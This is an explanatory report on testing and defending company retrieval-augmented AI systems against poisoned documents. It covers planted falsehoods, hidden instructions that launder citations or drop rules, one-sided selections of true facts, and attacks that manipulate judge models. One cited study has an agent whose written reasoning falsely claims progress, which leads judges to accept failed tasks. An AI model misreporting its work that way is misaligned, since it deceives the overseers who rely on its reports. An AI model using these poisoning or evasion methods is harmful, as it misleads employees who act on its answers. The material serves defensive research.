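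Amirshahi and colleagues scored only which side the answer took. An answer that correctly recommends a treatment but gives a false dose would count as correct, so the results don't show how often models mix true and false claims in one answer.

A model's stated confidence can't replace a check, because it can rise when the model gives a false answer. In Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, the search agents gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B gave the attacker's answer to about 80% of questions once a false document reached them, and their stated confidence rose. The rate for the larger agent was 22.9% when it had to find the false document among more than 100,000 clean ones. One sample document names Google as the buyer of Instagram, then describes Instagram as central to Facebook's advertising strategy, a contradiction a person would probably notice.

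### Omitted rules

The best measurements of omission come from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that writes clinical notes from recorded consultations. They removed one known fact from some notes, added or altered content in others, and asked language models to find the faults by comparing each note with the transcript.

Eight versions of a judge from the GPT family scored faulty notes and their correct versions. They gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted. Guessing would achieve 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to catch because they leave no false statement for the judge to point to.

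Changing the instructions didn't help much, but the judges did better when they had to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. The table shows results for 293 notes with an omission and 112 complete notes.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the note is accurate and complete, yes or no, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
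| Asked for a score from 0 to 10, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Facts listed and checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Facts listed and checked in one call, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The separate steps flag a note if any fact graded critical is missing, and they identify which one. They found 39.7% of the critical omissions. The single call found 58.9% at about a tenth of the cost, but it gives only a score. Its threshold also failed on notes from commercial products, where barely half of the notes with no confirmed fault received the full score, so Fox and colleagues had to set a new threshold.

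When the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, the single call caught four of 57 cases and the separate steps caught none. These misses may matter less in practice, because a careful reader can still find the fact.

The results also support judging facts individually rather than relying on an average. Each note had about 38 facts to check, so one omission barely changed the average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. In a subset of 131 notes with an omission, flagging a note when any critical fact was judged missing caught 20.6%, compared with 7.6% for flagging by average coverage. Both methods used the same judgments and had the same false-positive rate, 2.1%.

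None of these omissions came from an attack on a document collection, and no study here measures how often a check detects that an attacker has made a company's system leave out a rule. Company answers may be easier to check because a question usually involves a few facts rather than 38. But deciding which facts an answer needs can be harder, since a short answer may properly leave out details the employee didn't ask for.

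### Testing an answer for omissions

A company can apply the same procedure to its trusted documents:

1. Search the trusted documents for the employee's question, separately from the search that produced the answer.
2. Have a model list what those documents say on the question, including amounts, deadlines, conditions and exceptions. The model shouldn't see the answer, which could influence the list.
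3. Mark the items that would change what the employee does.
4. Look for each marked item in the answer and record whether it is present, partly present or absent.
5. Flag the answer if a marked item is absent, and show the reviewer the item and its source.

This reverses the support check. If $L$ is the list of marked items, $A$ the answer, and $\phi(A, f)$ returns 1 when the answer states or implies item $f$, the checker flags the answer when

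$$\min_{f \in L} \phi(A, f) = 0$$

In the running example, the list contains the 45-day due date from the contract and the $20,000 limit from the policy. Variant C fails because it omits the limit. Variants A and B also fail because they give $60,000 instead of $20,000. An answer with a weakened qualifier fails if the list says approval is compulsory and the judge reads the answer strictly.

Variant D passes if the list comes from the edited policy. An answer would also pass if an attacker deleted the rule from the policy, because the rule would then be missing from both the list and the answer. The checker should therefore build the list from the last approved version of the policy.

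Marking too many items causes false alarms. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes that lacked a merely supporting fact, detection rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but the share of complete notes flagged rose from 2.7% to 35.7%. For purchasing questions, a company might mark only approval requirements, amounts, deadlines and exceptions.

### Slanted selections of true facts

An attacker can mislead without writing anything false. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added one-sided documents on 42 controversial topics to a collection of about 52,000 documents. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and found that sources supported the claims in all of them.

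The researchers asked 210 questions and had a separate model label each answer as for, against or neutral. With $n$ usable answers, the stance score is

$$s = \frac{n_{\text{for}} - n_{\text{against}}}{n}$$

so 0 means that answers for and against are equally common. Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043 on the clean collection. With seven added documents per topic, the score moved to +0.373 or −0.325, depending on which side they took. On average, fewer than two of the five documents the model received were the attacker's. Even two added documents per topic moved the score to +0.115 or −0.129. Four other models also moved in the attacker's direction, although Gemma-4-31B moved little when the documents argued against.

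Each claim in such an answer can be true, correctly cited and consistent with the other documents, so the answer passes the support and agreement checks. Fact-checking may even help the attacker. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) tested an automated fact-checker on slanted and ordinary passages. The fact-checker supported 73% to 79% of the sentences it could verify in the slanted passages, and 63% in the ordinary ones. Checking provenance could still help if many of the favourable documents came from one account in a short time, but neither study tested this.

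Both teams change which documents reach the model. Yang and colleagues use a small classifier to label the stance of each retrieved document, then select two for, two against and one neutral. They also tell the model that the evidence may be one-sided. Together, these steps brought the score for Claude Opus 4.8 to between −0.034 and +0.024. At the highest level of poisoning, the instruction alone lowered the score only from +0.373 to +0.256, since it couldn't supply the missing evidence.

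Choosing equal numbers of positive and negative sources is not always fair. If nine of ten genuine reviews of a supplier are bad, choosing two good and two bad ones makes the supplier look better than it is. The method suits questions on which reasonable people disagree, so a company would need to separate those from questions with a settled answer.

Wu and Saxena measure stance with embeddings. They take passages with different views on the same question, find the direction in which their embeddings vary most, and use a new passage's position along it as its stance. These measurements agreed closely with GPT-5.2's ratings (rank correlation 0.91). Their filter, BiasDef, assumes that the attacker's passages are the most relevant to the question. It splits the passages into a more relevant and a less relevant group at the point where the two groups' stances differ most, then removes the more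 relevant group.

BiasDef removed every slanted passage from the top five for more than 70% of questions and reduced the bias in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6, depending on the model and dataset. But it looks for a cut-off even when there is no attack, and its score for retrieving relevant genuine passages then fell from 0.64 to 0.56. In a company, it could therefore remove the very policy that answers the question. The attack was weaker on questions with less room for opinion, so a question about which supplier to choose is a better target than one about an approval limit.

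Neither study reports how often its method would detect a particular slanted answer. A stance score describes many answers together, and one answer in favour of renewal may be correct. For an important recommendation, a checker could adapt the omission test by listing the points for and against in the trusted documents and looking for both in the answer. If the company's delivery records show four late shipments and the answer recommends renewal without mentioning them, a reviewer can see the omission, whether or not it was deliberate.

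## Measuring whether a check works before relying on it

Most of the recall figures so far come from public questions, small open models and attacks that the researchers wrote themselves, so a company needs to test a check on its own documents, with its own model. It can do this by planting falsehoods in a private copy of its collection and counting how many of the resulting answers the check flags.

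### Building the test set

Test questions should come from logs of what employees ask, and the people who own the documents should supply the correct answers. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) criticises public benchmarks such as Natural Questions because their simple factual questions don't reflect the long, dense documents in production systems.

Each question should run under several conditions, with the same model and settings throughout:

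| Condition | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | The collection as it stands | Ordinary false alarms |
| Honest conflict | Last year's policy gives $15,000 | False alarms from old versions and regional rules |
| Missing evidence | The search doesn't find the policy | Whether the check flags an answer that properly admits it doesn't know |
| False document, policy retrieved | Variant A | Recall when genuine evidence is present |
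| False document, policy missing | Only the wiki page reaches the model | Recall when nothing contradicts the attacker |
| In-place edit | Variant D | Recall when the attacker has changed the genuine source |
| Hidden instructions | Variants B and C | Recall on laundered citations and omissions |

Other researchers have used similar conditions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) includes questions whose evidence is missing, and *LatentAudit* (2026) tests passages on the right topic but from the wrong source, and passages that support only part of an answer.

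Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, describe a way to create false versions of source passages. A language model picks one claim that determines the answer, such as a 48% rise in attendance, and rewrites every passage that states it to say 35%. The change must be of an allowed type and alter the answer. The rewritten passages must agree with one another, contain no trace of the old figure, and contradict the originals. Of 300 changes, 275 met all these conditions. Rewriting every copy creates the hardest case for an agreement check. To find out whether a surviving copy would expose an edit, the tester can change only some copies, such as a policy but not the training slides that repeat it.

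Each question also needs a run without the planted documents. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran every question four times, with and without the planted documents and with and without the defence. On HotpotQA, 17 of 100 answers from Llama-3-8B contained the attacker's answer even with no planted documents. A tester who ran the questions only with the planted documents would have counted these as successful attacks.

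A detector's catch rate can also depend on how many passages the attacker plants. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for an unusual gap between the search scores of the retrieved passages. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA answers that contained the attacker's answer. With five, it caught none of 96, because the planted passages filled the whole retrieved set and there were no genuine passages to compare them with. A company that tested the detector with only one planted passage per question would have missed this failure.

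### The 2025 poisoning benchmark

The amount of genuine evidence has an equally large effect. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences on five public question sets. They also made two larger versions of each set by adding texts that contain the correct answer. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved texts.

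| Attack | Original collection | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Injected instructions | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original collection, the system retrieved only one text with the correct answer for most questions. The added texts displaced attacker's texts from the retrieved set and gave the model more evidence for the right answer. They weakened the CorruptRAG-AK attack least because it makes each planted text as persuasive as possible. Many company facts appear in only one document, so the original collection is probably the better guide to enterprise systems.

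On the original collection, a perplexity filter left PoisonedRAG's success rate almost unchanged at 60%, while RobustRAG lowered it to 31% and TrustRAG to 5%. TrustRAG removes suspicious groups of similar passages, then has the model settle the remaining conflicts using its own knowledge, which won't cover a company's internal rules.

Newer models were not reliably safer. Injected instructions succeeded 65% of the time even against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant of the ten models in the benchmark. These models date from 2025, so the benchmark is now more useful as a design for tests than as a ranking of products.

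### Three labels for the same case

A tester can label a case as poisoned because a false document exists in the collection, because the search retrieved it, or because the answer repeats its claim. The choice can change recall considerably. Suppose a company plants false documents for 100 questions, leaves 900 others alone, and gets these results:

| Group | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False document retrieved, claim repeated | 40 | 36 |
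| False document retrieved, claim not repeated | 40 | 14 |
| False document not retrieved | 20 | 1 |
| No false document | 900 | 45 |

The same flags then give three different results:

| A case is poisoned if | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A false document exists | 51 of 100 (51%) | 45 of 900 (5.0%) |
| The search retrieved it | 50 of 80 (63%) | 46 of 920 (5.0%) |
| The answer repeats it | 36 of 40 (90%) | 60 of 960 (6.3%) |

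For a check on answers, the last label is the most useful because it identifies the answers that could mislead an employee. A filter that screens documents should catch every planted document that the search retrieves, whether or not the document changes the model's answer. The Tampere agent's recall figures, for example, are for contaminated inputs. The tester should record all three labels because they are difficult to reconstruct later.

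Searching for an attacker's claim can also overcount the answers that endorse it, because an answer may mention the claim in order to reject it. In a HotpotQA test with one planted passage, Dahal and Xiong's text search found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 answers both with and without TrustRAG, so the defence appeared useless. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the count fell from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it. The model's counts are approximate because it marked about ten answers in each group as uncertain.

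A judge's labels need checking by hand. In Dahal and Xiong's sample of 95 answers, the judge left 26 undecided and agreed with people on 64 of the other 69. Zhao and colleagues found 98% of their judge's verdicts correct in a random sample of 150. Dahal and Xiong deliberately oversampled difficult cases, which probably explains much of the difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack can appear successful because it exploits the judge that scores it, so the hand-checked sample should include attacked answers.

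Tests should report results separately for blended answers, which give both the true and false versions of a claim. Selvam and Ghosh gave GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the original passages and asked them to find factual errors in answers written from altered versions. The models flagged 84.6% of the answers that gave only the false version of the claim, but 66.7% of the blended answers. Blended answers were much rarer in the test, so a single recall figure would have hidden the lower result.

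An omission doesn't repeat anything, so the tester has to label it by comparing the answer with the unattacked run.

Some flags that look like false alarms may be correct. Selvam and Ghosh's automatic labels recorded only whether an answer adopted the planted claim, while the judges looked for any error. A review of 25 flags on answers that seemed to have avoided the planted claim found no definite false alarm. Most of the flagged answers contained a different error, and the rest were mislabelled or unclear.

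### Whether the check uses the documents

A check can score well by relying on an irrelevant feature of the test cases. On Kumar and Sahaym's medical passages, a detector that measured only the length of a text caught every planted passage with no false alarms. A company can run the same detector on its own test set. If length alone separates planted texts from genuine ones, the test can't show whether a more elaborate check uses the content.

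Checks on answers have a similar problem. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* (ICML 2026), Magata and Shimomura examined detectors that use a model's internal values to separate supported answers from invented ones. They gave the model the question, documents and answer, then only the question and answer, and finally the answer alone.

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, one detector scored 0.97 with the full input. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A detector that guesses scores about $b$, the share of invented answers in the test. The part of the result that the answer alone can explain is

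$$\frac{A_{\text{answer}} - b}{A_{\text{full}} - b} = 80.6\%$$

where $A_{\text{answer}}$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ are the scores with the answer alone and with everything. If half the answers were invented, the detector would score about 0.88 without seeing a single document.

The effect was even stronger on a set whose false answers Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, where using only the answer worked nearly as well as using the full input. It was much weaker on TruthfulQA, whose false answers people wrote. Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and replaced the answers with meaningless codes. These controls suggest the signal came from the natural wording of the answers rather than a simple fault in the test.

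Before relying on a check that is supposed to compare answers with documents, a company should rerun it with the documents removed or swapped for those of another question. If the check still catches most of the manipulated answers, it is using something other than the comparison, such as the answers' wording. A check that relies on wording could miss an altered approval limit, because "$60,000" reads as naturally as "$20,000".

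### When manipulation is rare

A check that looks accurate in a test may produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose an attacker has manipulated 10 of 10,000 answers, and the check has a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 6.4%, the deletion test's figures in *CiteShade*. It flags

$$0.77 \times 10 \approx 8 \text{ manipulated answers} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.064 \times 9{,}990 \approx 639 \text{ clean ones.}$$

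Only about one flag in 80 is right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is manipulated, the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $R$ is recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. For half the flags to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08%, or eight clean answers in 10,000.

A test set usually hides this problem because it contains far more attacks than real use does. If half the test cases were manipulated, the same check would have a precision of 92%. A company should therefore calculate precision from its own estimate of how common manipulation is. Because it can't know the exact rate, it can try several, such as one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

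A second check can help if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates and that the company acts only when both flag an answer, except where stated. In the partly shared case, the second check repeats 40% of the first check's false alarms and confirms 90% of its correct flags.

| Arrangement | Manipulated answers flagged, of 10 | Clean answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
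|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 7.7 | 639 | 1 in 84 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 5.9 | 41 | 1 in 8 |
| Both must flag, partly shared errors | 6.9 | 256 | 1 in 38 |
| Both must flag, identical errors | 7.7 | 639 | 1 in 84 |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 9.5 | 1,238 | 1 in 132 |

Two language models reading the same text are unlikely to be independent. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, judges from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families agreed unanimously on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings, so a second judge would have changed very few verdicts. A check that uses different evidence, such as the policy's version history, is more likely to remove false alarms. The company can measure this by running the second check on the answers the first one wrongly flagged.

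### How many cases a test needs

Small tests give very uncertain results. If a check catches 6 of 15 poisoned cases, its measured recall is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%. This is the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when the sample is small or the rate is near 0% or 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

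where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ the number of cases, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval.

| Poisoned cases | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 20–64% |
| 100 | 40 | 31–50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35–45% |

Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the width of the interval. The company needs enough cases of each type of manipulation, because 100 cases split evenly across five types leave only 20 of each.

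Estimating the false-positive rate takes even more data. The 6.4% in the base-rate example matches 3 false alarms among 47 answers, which gives an interval of about 2% to 17%, or about 220 to 1,700 false alarms in 10,000 answers. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.08%, a company would need around 3,800 clean answers with no false alarms. Clean answers are much easier to collect than poisoned ones because ordinary use produces them, but someone still has to review any flagged answers in case they include a real attack.

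These intervals assume that the cases are independent. Ten questions about the same planted document are closer to one case than to ten, because whatever makes the document easy or hard to detect affects them all. Dahal and Xiong used groups of ten questions that shared planted passages, so they resampled whole groups instead of individual questions when comparing defences. A company can do the same by grouping its cases by planted document.

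### Setting the threshold

The company should choose a check's threshold on one set of answers and measure the check on another, with no document in both. If it uses the same answers for both steps, the check will look better than it is. *LatentAudit* chooses its threshold on a calibration set and freezes it before the evaluation.

The usual ways of choosing a threshold don't suit rare manipulation. *LatentAudit* maximises recall minus the false-positive rate, which treats a percentage point of each as equally important. In the example with 10,000 answers, an extra point of recall catches a tenth of one manipulated answer on average, while an extra point of false positives flags about 100 clean ones. *InterpDetect* (2025) chooses thresholds for RAGAS and another commercial tool, TruLens, by maximising F1. The threshold that maximises F1 depends on the share of bad answers in the test set,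 which is usually far higher than in practice.

A more practical way for a company to set the threshold is to start from the number of flags its reviewers can handle. If a system gives 2,000 answers a day and reviewers can look at 20, the false-positive rate can be at most about 1%. The company then sets the threshold so that 1% of clean answers score above it. This takes a large clean sample, because with only 200 answers the threshold depends on the two highest scores.

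A threshold that works for one collection may fail on another. Kumar and Sahaym set a detector called DRS to flag 1% of genuine documents, but it flagged 3.5% of medical passages and 15.4% of general ones. TrustRAG's first filter, which has fixed thresholds, removed 1.4% of genuine medical passages and 66.5% of financial ones. A threshold may also fail when the model changes. In the deletion test, it was zero for one model and over 100 for another.

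A detector can rank documents well but still miss most planted ones because its threshold is wrong. After Kumar and Sahaym removed the difference in length from their medical test, their detector still scored a planted document higher than a genuine one about 95% of the time. But at its original threshold, it missed 98.6% of planted documents. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it would have missed 32.1%. A company that measured only the ranking would not have found this problem.

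The company should therefore refit the threshold after changing the model, the search system, the way it splits documents, or the kinds of documents in the collection. The clean answers for refitting can come from recent use. The company should also rerun the poisoned cases, because a threshold that restores the old false-positive rate may lower recall.

### Testing against someone who knows the check

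In an adaptive test, a tester who knows how the check works revises the planted document to try to get it past the check, while keeping its false claim. Without such a test, high recall may only show that the attacker wasn't trying to avoid detection. In *TriShieldRAG*, for example, attack success rose from 1% to 62% once the attacker adapted. Kumar and Sahaym's adaptive attacker got 97.7% of its documents past their detector.

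Even an attacker who doesn't know about a check may avoid it by writing differently from earlier attackers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested RAGDefender, a filter with a reported detection rate of 94%, on fluent false evidence and found that it detected 27% to 38%.

An evasion should count only if the search still retrieves the revised document and the answer still contains the false claim. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's medical tests, a detector missed every planted document that the search retrieved, but only 18% of the planted documents were still retrievable after revision. The real success rate was therefore at most 18%, not 100%.

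The company should also record how much effort the tester spent. Kumar and Sahaym, for example, allowed up to 500 queries per document. An employee who can ask unlimited questions might do better, so a tester's failure to evade the check in an adaptive test doesn't prove that the check is safe. Testing a check with documents designed to evade a different one gives only a minimum estimate of its weakness.

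### When the attacker's text reaches the checker

A language model that judges answers can be manipulated through the text it reads, as can the model that writes them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found significant vulnerabilities in systems that use such judges. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attack changed the judge's result in 73.8% of attempts on the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and 72.3% on the 27-billion version, so the larger model was hardly safer. Attacks designed for one open model also worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so keeping the judge's identity secret offers limited protection.

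A judge's accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't predict its accuracy on manipulated ones. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a software agent has completed its task. When the agent's written reasoning falsely described progress, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V wrongly accepted failed tasks 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Judges with similar F1 scores on the original reasoning differed in how much the false reasoning affected them. A support checker faces the same risk, although the judges in this study weren't checking citations.

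Even a small amount of extra text may affect a checker. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) studied guardrail models, which decide whether a request or an answer is safe. Adding one retrieved document significantly changed their verdicts, but adding more documents changed few additional verdicts.

Entailment models return only a label, so they are less exposed to hidden instructions, but false evidence can still mislead them. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt ReliabilityRAG's contradiction filter and tested it on questions with ten candidate passages each, five of them planted. The filter missed 93.5% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and removed 45.8% of the genuine ones. With half the candidates planted, the filter's assumption that most passages are genuine no longer held, and a live system can't detect when that has happened.

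An attacker can also damage a checker through its training data. Qazi and colleagues added false evidence to the collection used to train a fact-checking classifier based on DeBERTa, a model that many entailment checkers also use. The false texts made up 7.4% of the collection. In the worst case, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.28 to 0.15 on test questions with clean evidence. This result comes from one training run of a classifier that was already weak, but a company that trains a checker on its own documents should use only approved versions of them.

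A company can test a judge by running it on each answer with and without the planted document in its input, keeping the answer and the genuine evidence the same. A changed verdict suggests that the document influenced the judge, though some changes are legitimate if the judge's task is to compare documents. For a support check, the company can give the judge only the claim and the cited passage. If the judge refuses to answer or returns something unreadable, the system should flag the answer, since otherwise an attacker could get past the check by making the judge fail.

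## Ordering the checks and handling a flagged answer

Some checks need only a database lookup, while others require running the model several more times. A practical order is to run the fast checks first on every answer, then the slow ones only on answers that could do harm.

### A working order

1. Record what the model read. The system should save the question, the answer, the identifier and version of each retrieved document, and the exact text of each passage. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, build their method for investigating wrong answers on such a record, which also notes where each passage begins and ends. This step comes first because people edit files and the index changes, so nobody can reliably reconstruct the retrieved set later. The record contains confidential text and needs the same access restrictions as the documents.
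2. Check origin. The checker looks up who can edit each retrieved document and whether someone has approved that version. This takes no model calls, and the result decides which documents the support check can rely on.
3. Check support claim by claim, against the cited passage and then against trusted documents. A failure here identifies a particular claim, so a reviewer knows where to look.
4. Look for contradictions between documents, and for important facts that the answer leaves out. This takes more calls and raises more false alarms, because old versions and regional rules also conflict. The labels from step 2 help to explain those conflicts.
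5. Run deletion tests on flagged answers and on high-stakes ones, such as those that give an approval limit, a bank account or a legal deadline.

An answer that passes one check should still go on to the next, because every variant in the running example can pass at least one check.

### What each check costs

The table shows the number of extra model calls for a one-part question with five retrieved documents and an answer that makes three claims, each with one citation.

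| Check | Extra model calls | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and origin | None | Before the employee sees the answer |
| Support from the cited passages | 3 | Before |
| Support from five trusted passages | Up to 15 | Before, with the calls in parallel |
| Contradictions | 5 short answers and up to 10 comparisons | Before, with some delay |
| Deletion test | 5 answers | Before for high-stakes answers, otherwise afterwards |

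The comparisons can use a small entailment model, but the deletion test needs the model that wrote the answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured 1.3 to 1.4 seconds for an ordinary answer with GPT-4o-mini. At that speed, the test's five extra answers would add about 6.5 seconds if generated one after another, or roughly double the wait if generated in parallel. Testing every answer would add five model calls per answer, while testing one in twenty would add an average of 0.25.

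Deletion tests become much slower on long inputs because there are more pieces to remove and more text to read each time. When Wang and colleagues removed 100-word passages one at a time with Llama-3.1-8B, the test took 192 seconds for inputs averaging 11,000 words and 464 seconds for inputs averaging 18,000. A checker can save time by removing whole documents first, then testing passages only within the influential document.

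### Which check catches which variant

| Variant | Origin | Support | Contradictions | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $60,000, citing the attacker's page | Catches it if the wiki page has a low-trust label | Catches it only if trusted documents must support the claim | Catches it if the checker finds both the policy and the wiki page | Passes it, but identifies the wiki page as the source |
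| B: $60,000, citing the genuine policy | Catches it only if the checker looks at every retrieved document, not just the cited one | Catches it if the checker reads the cited passage, not the whole retrieved set | Catches it if the checker finds both documents | Catches it if only one document gives $60,000 |
| C: approval rule left out | Shows at most that a low-trust page was in the retrieved set | Misses it, unless the checker also looks for missing facts | Catches it only if the checker compares the retrieved documents, not just the answer's claims | Catches it only if the checker writes new answers and looks for added facts |
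| D: $60,000, citing the edited policy | Catches it if the checker consults the approval and version history | Catches it only if the checker reads the last approved version | Catches it only if another document or system still gives $20,000 | Passes it, because the model did use the policy |

The contradiction check would also flag the correct answer whenever the wiki page is in the retrieved set. It can detect that the documents disagree, but identifying the figure finance approved requires the origin labels.

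### Whether readers open the sources

Giving employees links to check for themselves isn't enough, because most readers don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Citations raised trust even when they were random links from other people's questions, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

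The rate is lower still on the public web. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Employees making a purchase have more at stake than someone searching the web, so they may check more often.

People asked to judge an answer's accuracy don't necessarily open its sources either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a much larger experiment, found no evidence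 that people noticed invalid references, even when they spent more time on the answer and clicked more.

None of these studies showed employees two company documents that disagreed, so it is unknown how often employees would notice such a conflict. The low rates of checking suggest that the warning should be in the answer itself, with the relevant text beside it.

What the system shows beside the answer also affects how well people catch errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge answers about three science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each participant received the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation written by a language model. People judged faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, and about as accurately. The explanations also saved time but made people less likely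 to detect errors. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify the answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. For complex answers, the full document may still be better.

Their method of choosing paragraphs would need to change for manipulated answers. It searched for text that shared words with the answer, and a search for "$60,000" would favour the attacker's page. The checker should instead search the trusted documents using the employee's question.

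### Responding to a flag

The right response depends on what the check found.

| Finding | Response | What the employee sees |
|---|---|---|
| Two documents disagree | Show both | The policy, which finance approved, gives $20,000. A wiki page that any employee can edit gives $60,000. |
| One claim has no trusted support | Give the supported part and name the gap | The invoice is due in 45 days. No approved document confirms the approval limit. |
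| The main claim has no trusted support | Decline and give a contact | No approved document answers this question. Please ask the purchasing team. |
| A trusted document has an unapproved change | Withhold the figure and alert the owner | The approval limit is under review. Please ask finance before you buy. |

If the system removes an unsupported claim without mentioning the gap, it produces variant C.

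Declining too often also causes harm, and can be what the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks designed to make a system refuse questions, which succeeded on 69% to 100% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and five planted texts per question. If any disagreement leads to a refusal, an attacker can block answers about a policy by adding a page that contradicts it. Showing both the approved figure and the conflicting one avoids the refusal.

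Warnings should describe the disagreement without suggesting an attack. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) examined web search results for 458 questions and found differences between the sources for 297. These included complementary information, differing opinions and outdated facts. Only five of the 297 involved misinformation. Company documents will have a different mix, but honest differences are likely to outnumber attacks there too.

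Flags that need human review should go to the document's owner, along with the claim, the passages and their versions. The owner should be the team responsible for the rule, not the last person to edit the file, who may be the attacker. If the owner's account made the change, a second approver should review it.

### Tracing a reported wrong answer

Some manipulated answers will pass every check, and the company will learn of them only when an employee reports a mistake. The investigation can start with the saved passages. If only one of them gives $60,000, an ordinary text search will find it in seconds. Special methods help when the attacker has disguised the claim, when several documents together produced it, or when other false documents remain in the collection.

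*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates methods that trace an answer to parts of the model's input, such as TracLLM, from methods that trace it to stored documents, such as RAGForensics and RAGOrigin.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from the question and the reported wrong answer. It retrieves five texts and asks a language model whether each one would lead to that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the texts that would and retrieves more until it has found five that wouldn't. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, it missed 0% to 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the genuine ones, depending on the attack and dataset. When the attacker knew the method and tried to mislead the model, neither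 error rate exceeded 5%.

RAGForensics did much worse on attacks that cause refusals. In the later RAGOrigin study, by several of the same researchers, it missed 54% to 87% of the texts planted for these attacks in tests on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The researchers attribute this to instructions in the texts that misled the judge.

RAGOrigin relies on several signals instead of one model's assessment. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and has the model answer from the first five texts, then the next five, and so on. It stops when half the groups fail to reproduce the wrong answer. For example, if the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, the search covers 20 texts. This can find false documents that ranked just below the retrieved set and would move into it once the higher-ranked ones were removed.

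Each text $u$ in this range then receives a responsibility score:

$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

$ES$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question. $SC$ measures how well a small model can predict the question from the text, and $GC$ how well it can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question. RAGOrigin puts all three on a common scale, shown by the bars, before averaging them. It then divides the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the attacker's.

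Across nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones. These rates were at most 4% and 2% for answers that mixed true and false statements. Adding ten relevant texts per question after the incident made little difference, so an investigation can still succeed after the collection has changed.

These tests usually used five planted texts per question, which are easier to find than a single edited policy. RAGOrigin also always forms two groups, so it will attribute the answer to some document even if the model invented it. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues ask the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the mistake to the model. This check correctly identified 97% of the mistakes that no attack had caused. It may work less well on company facts, because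 a model that invents an approval limit may invent a different one each time.

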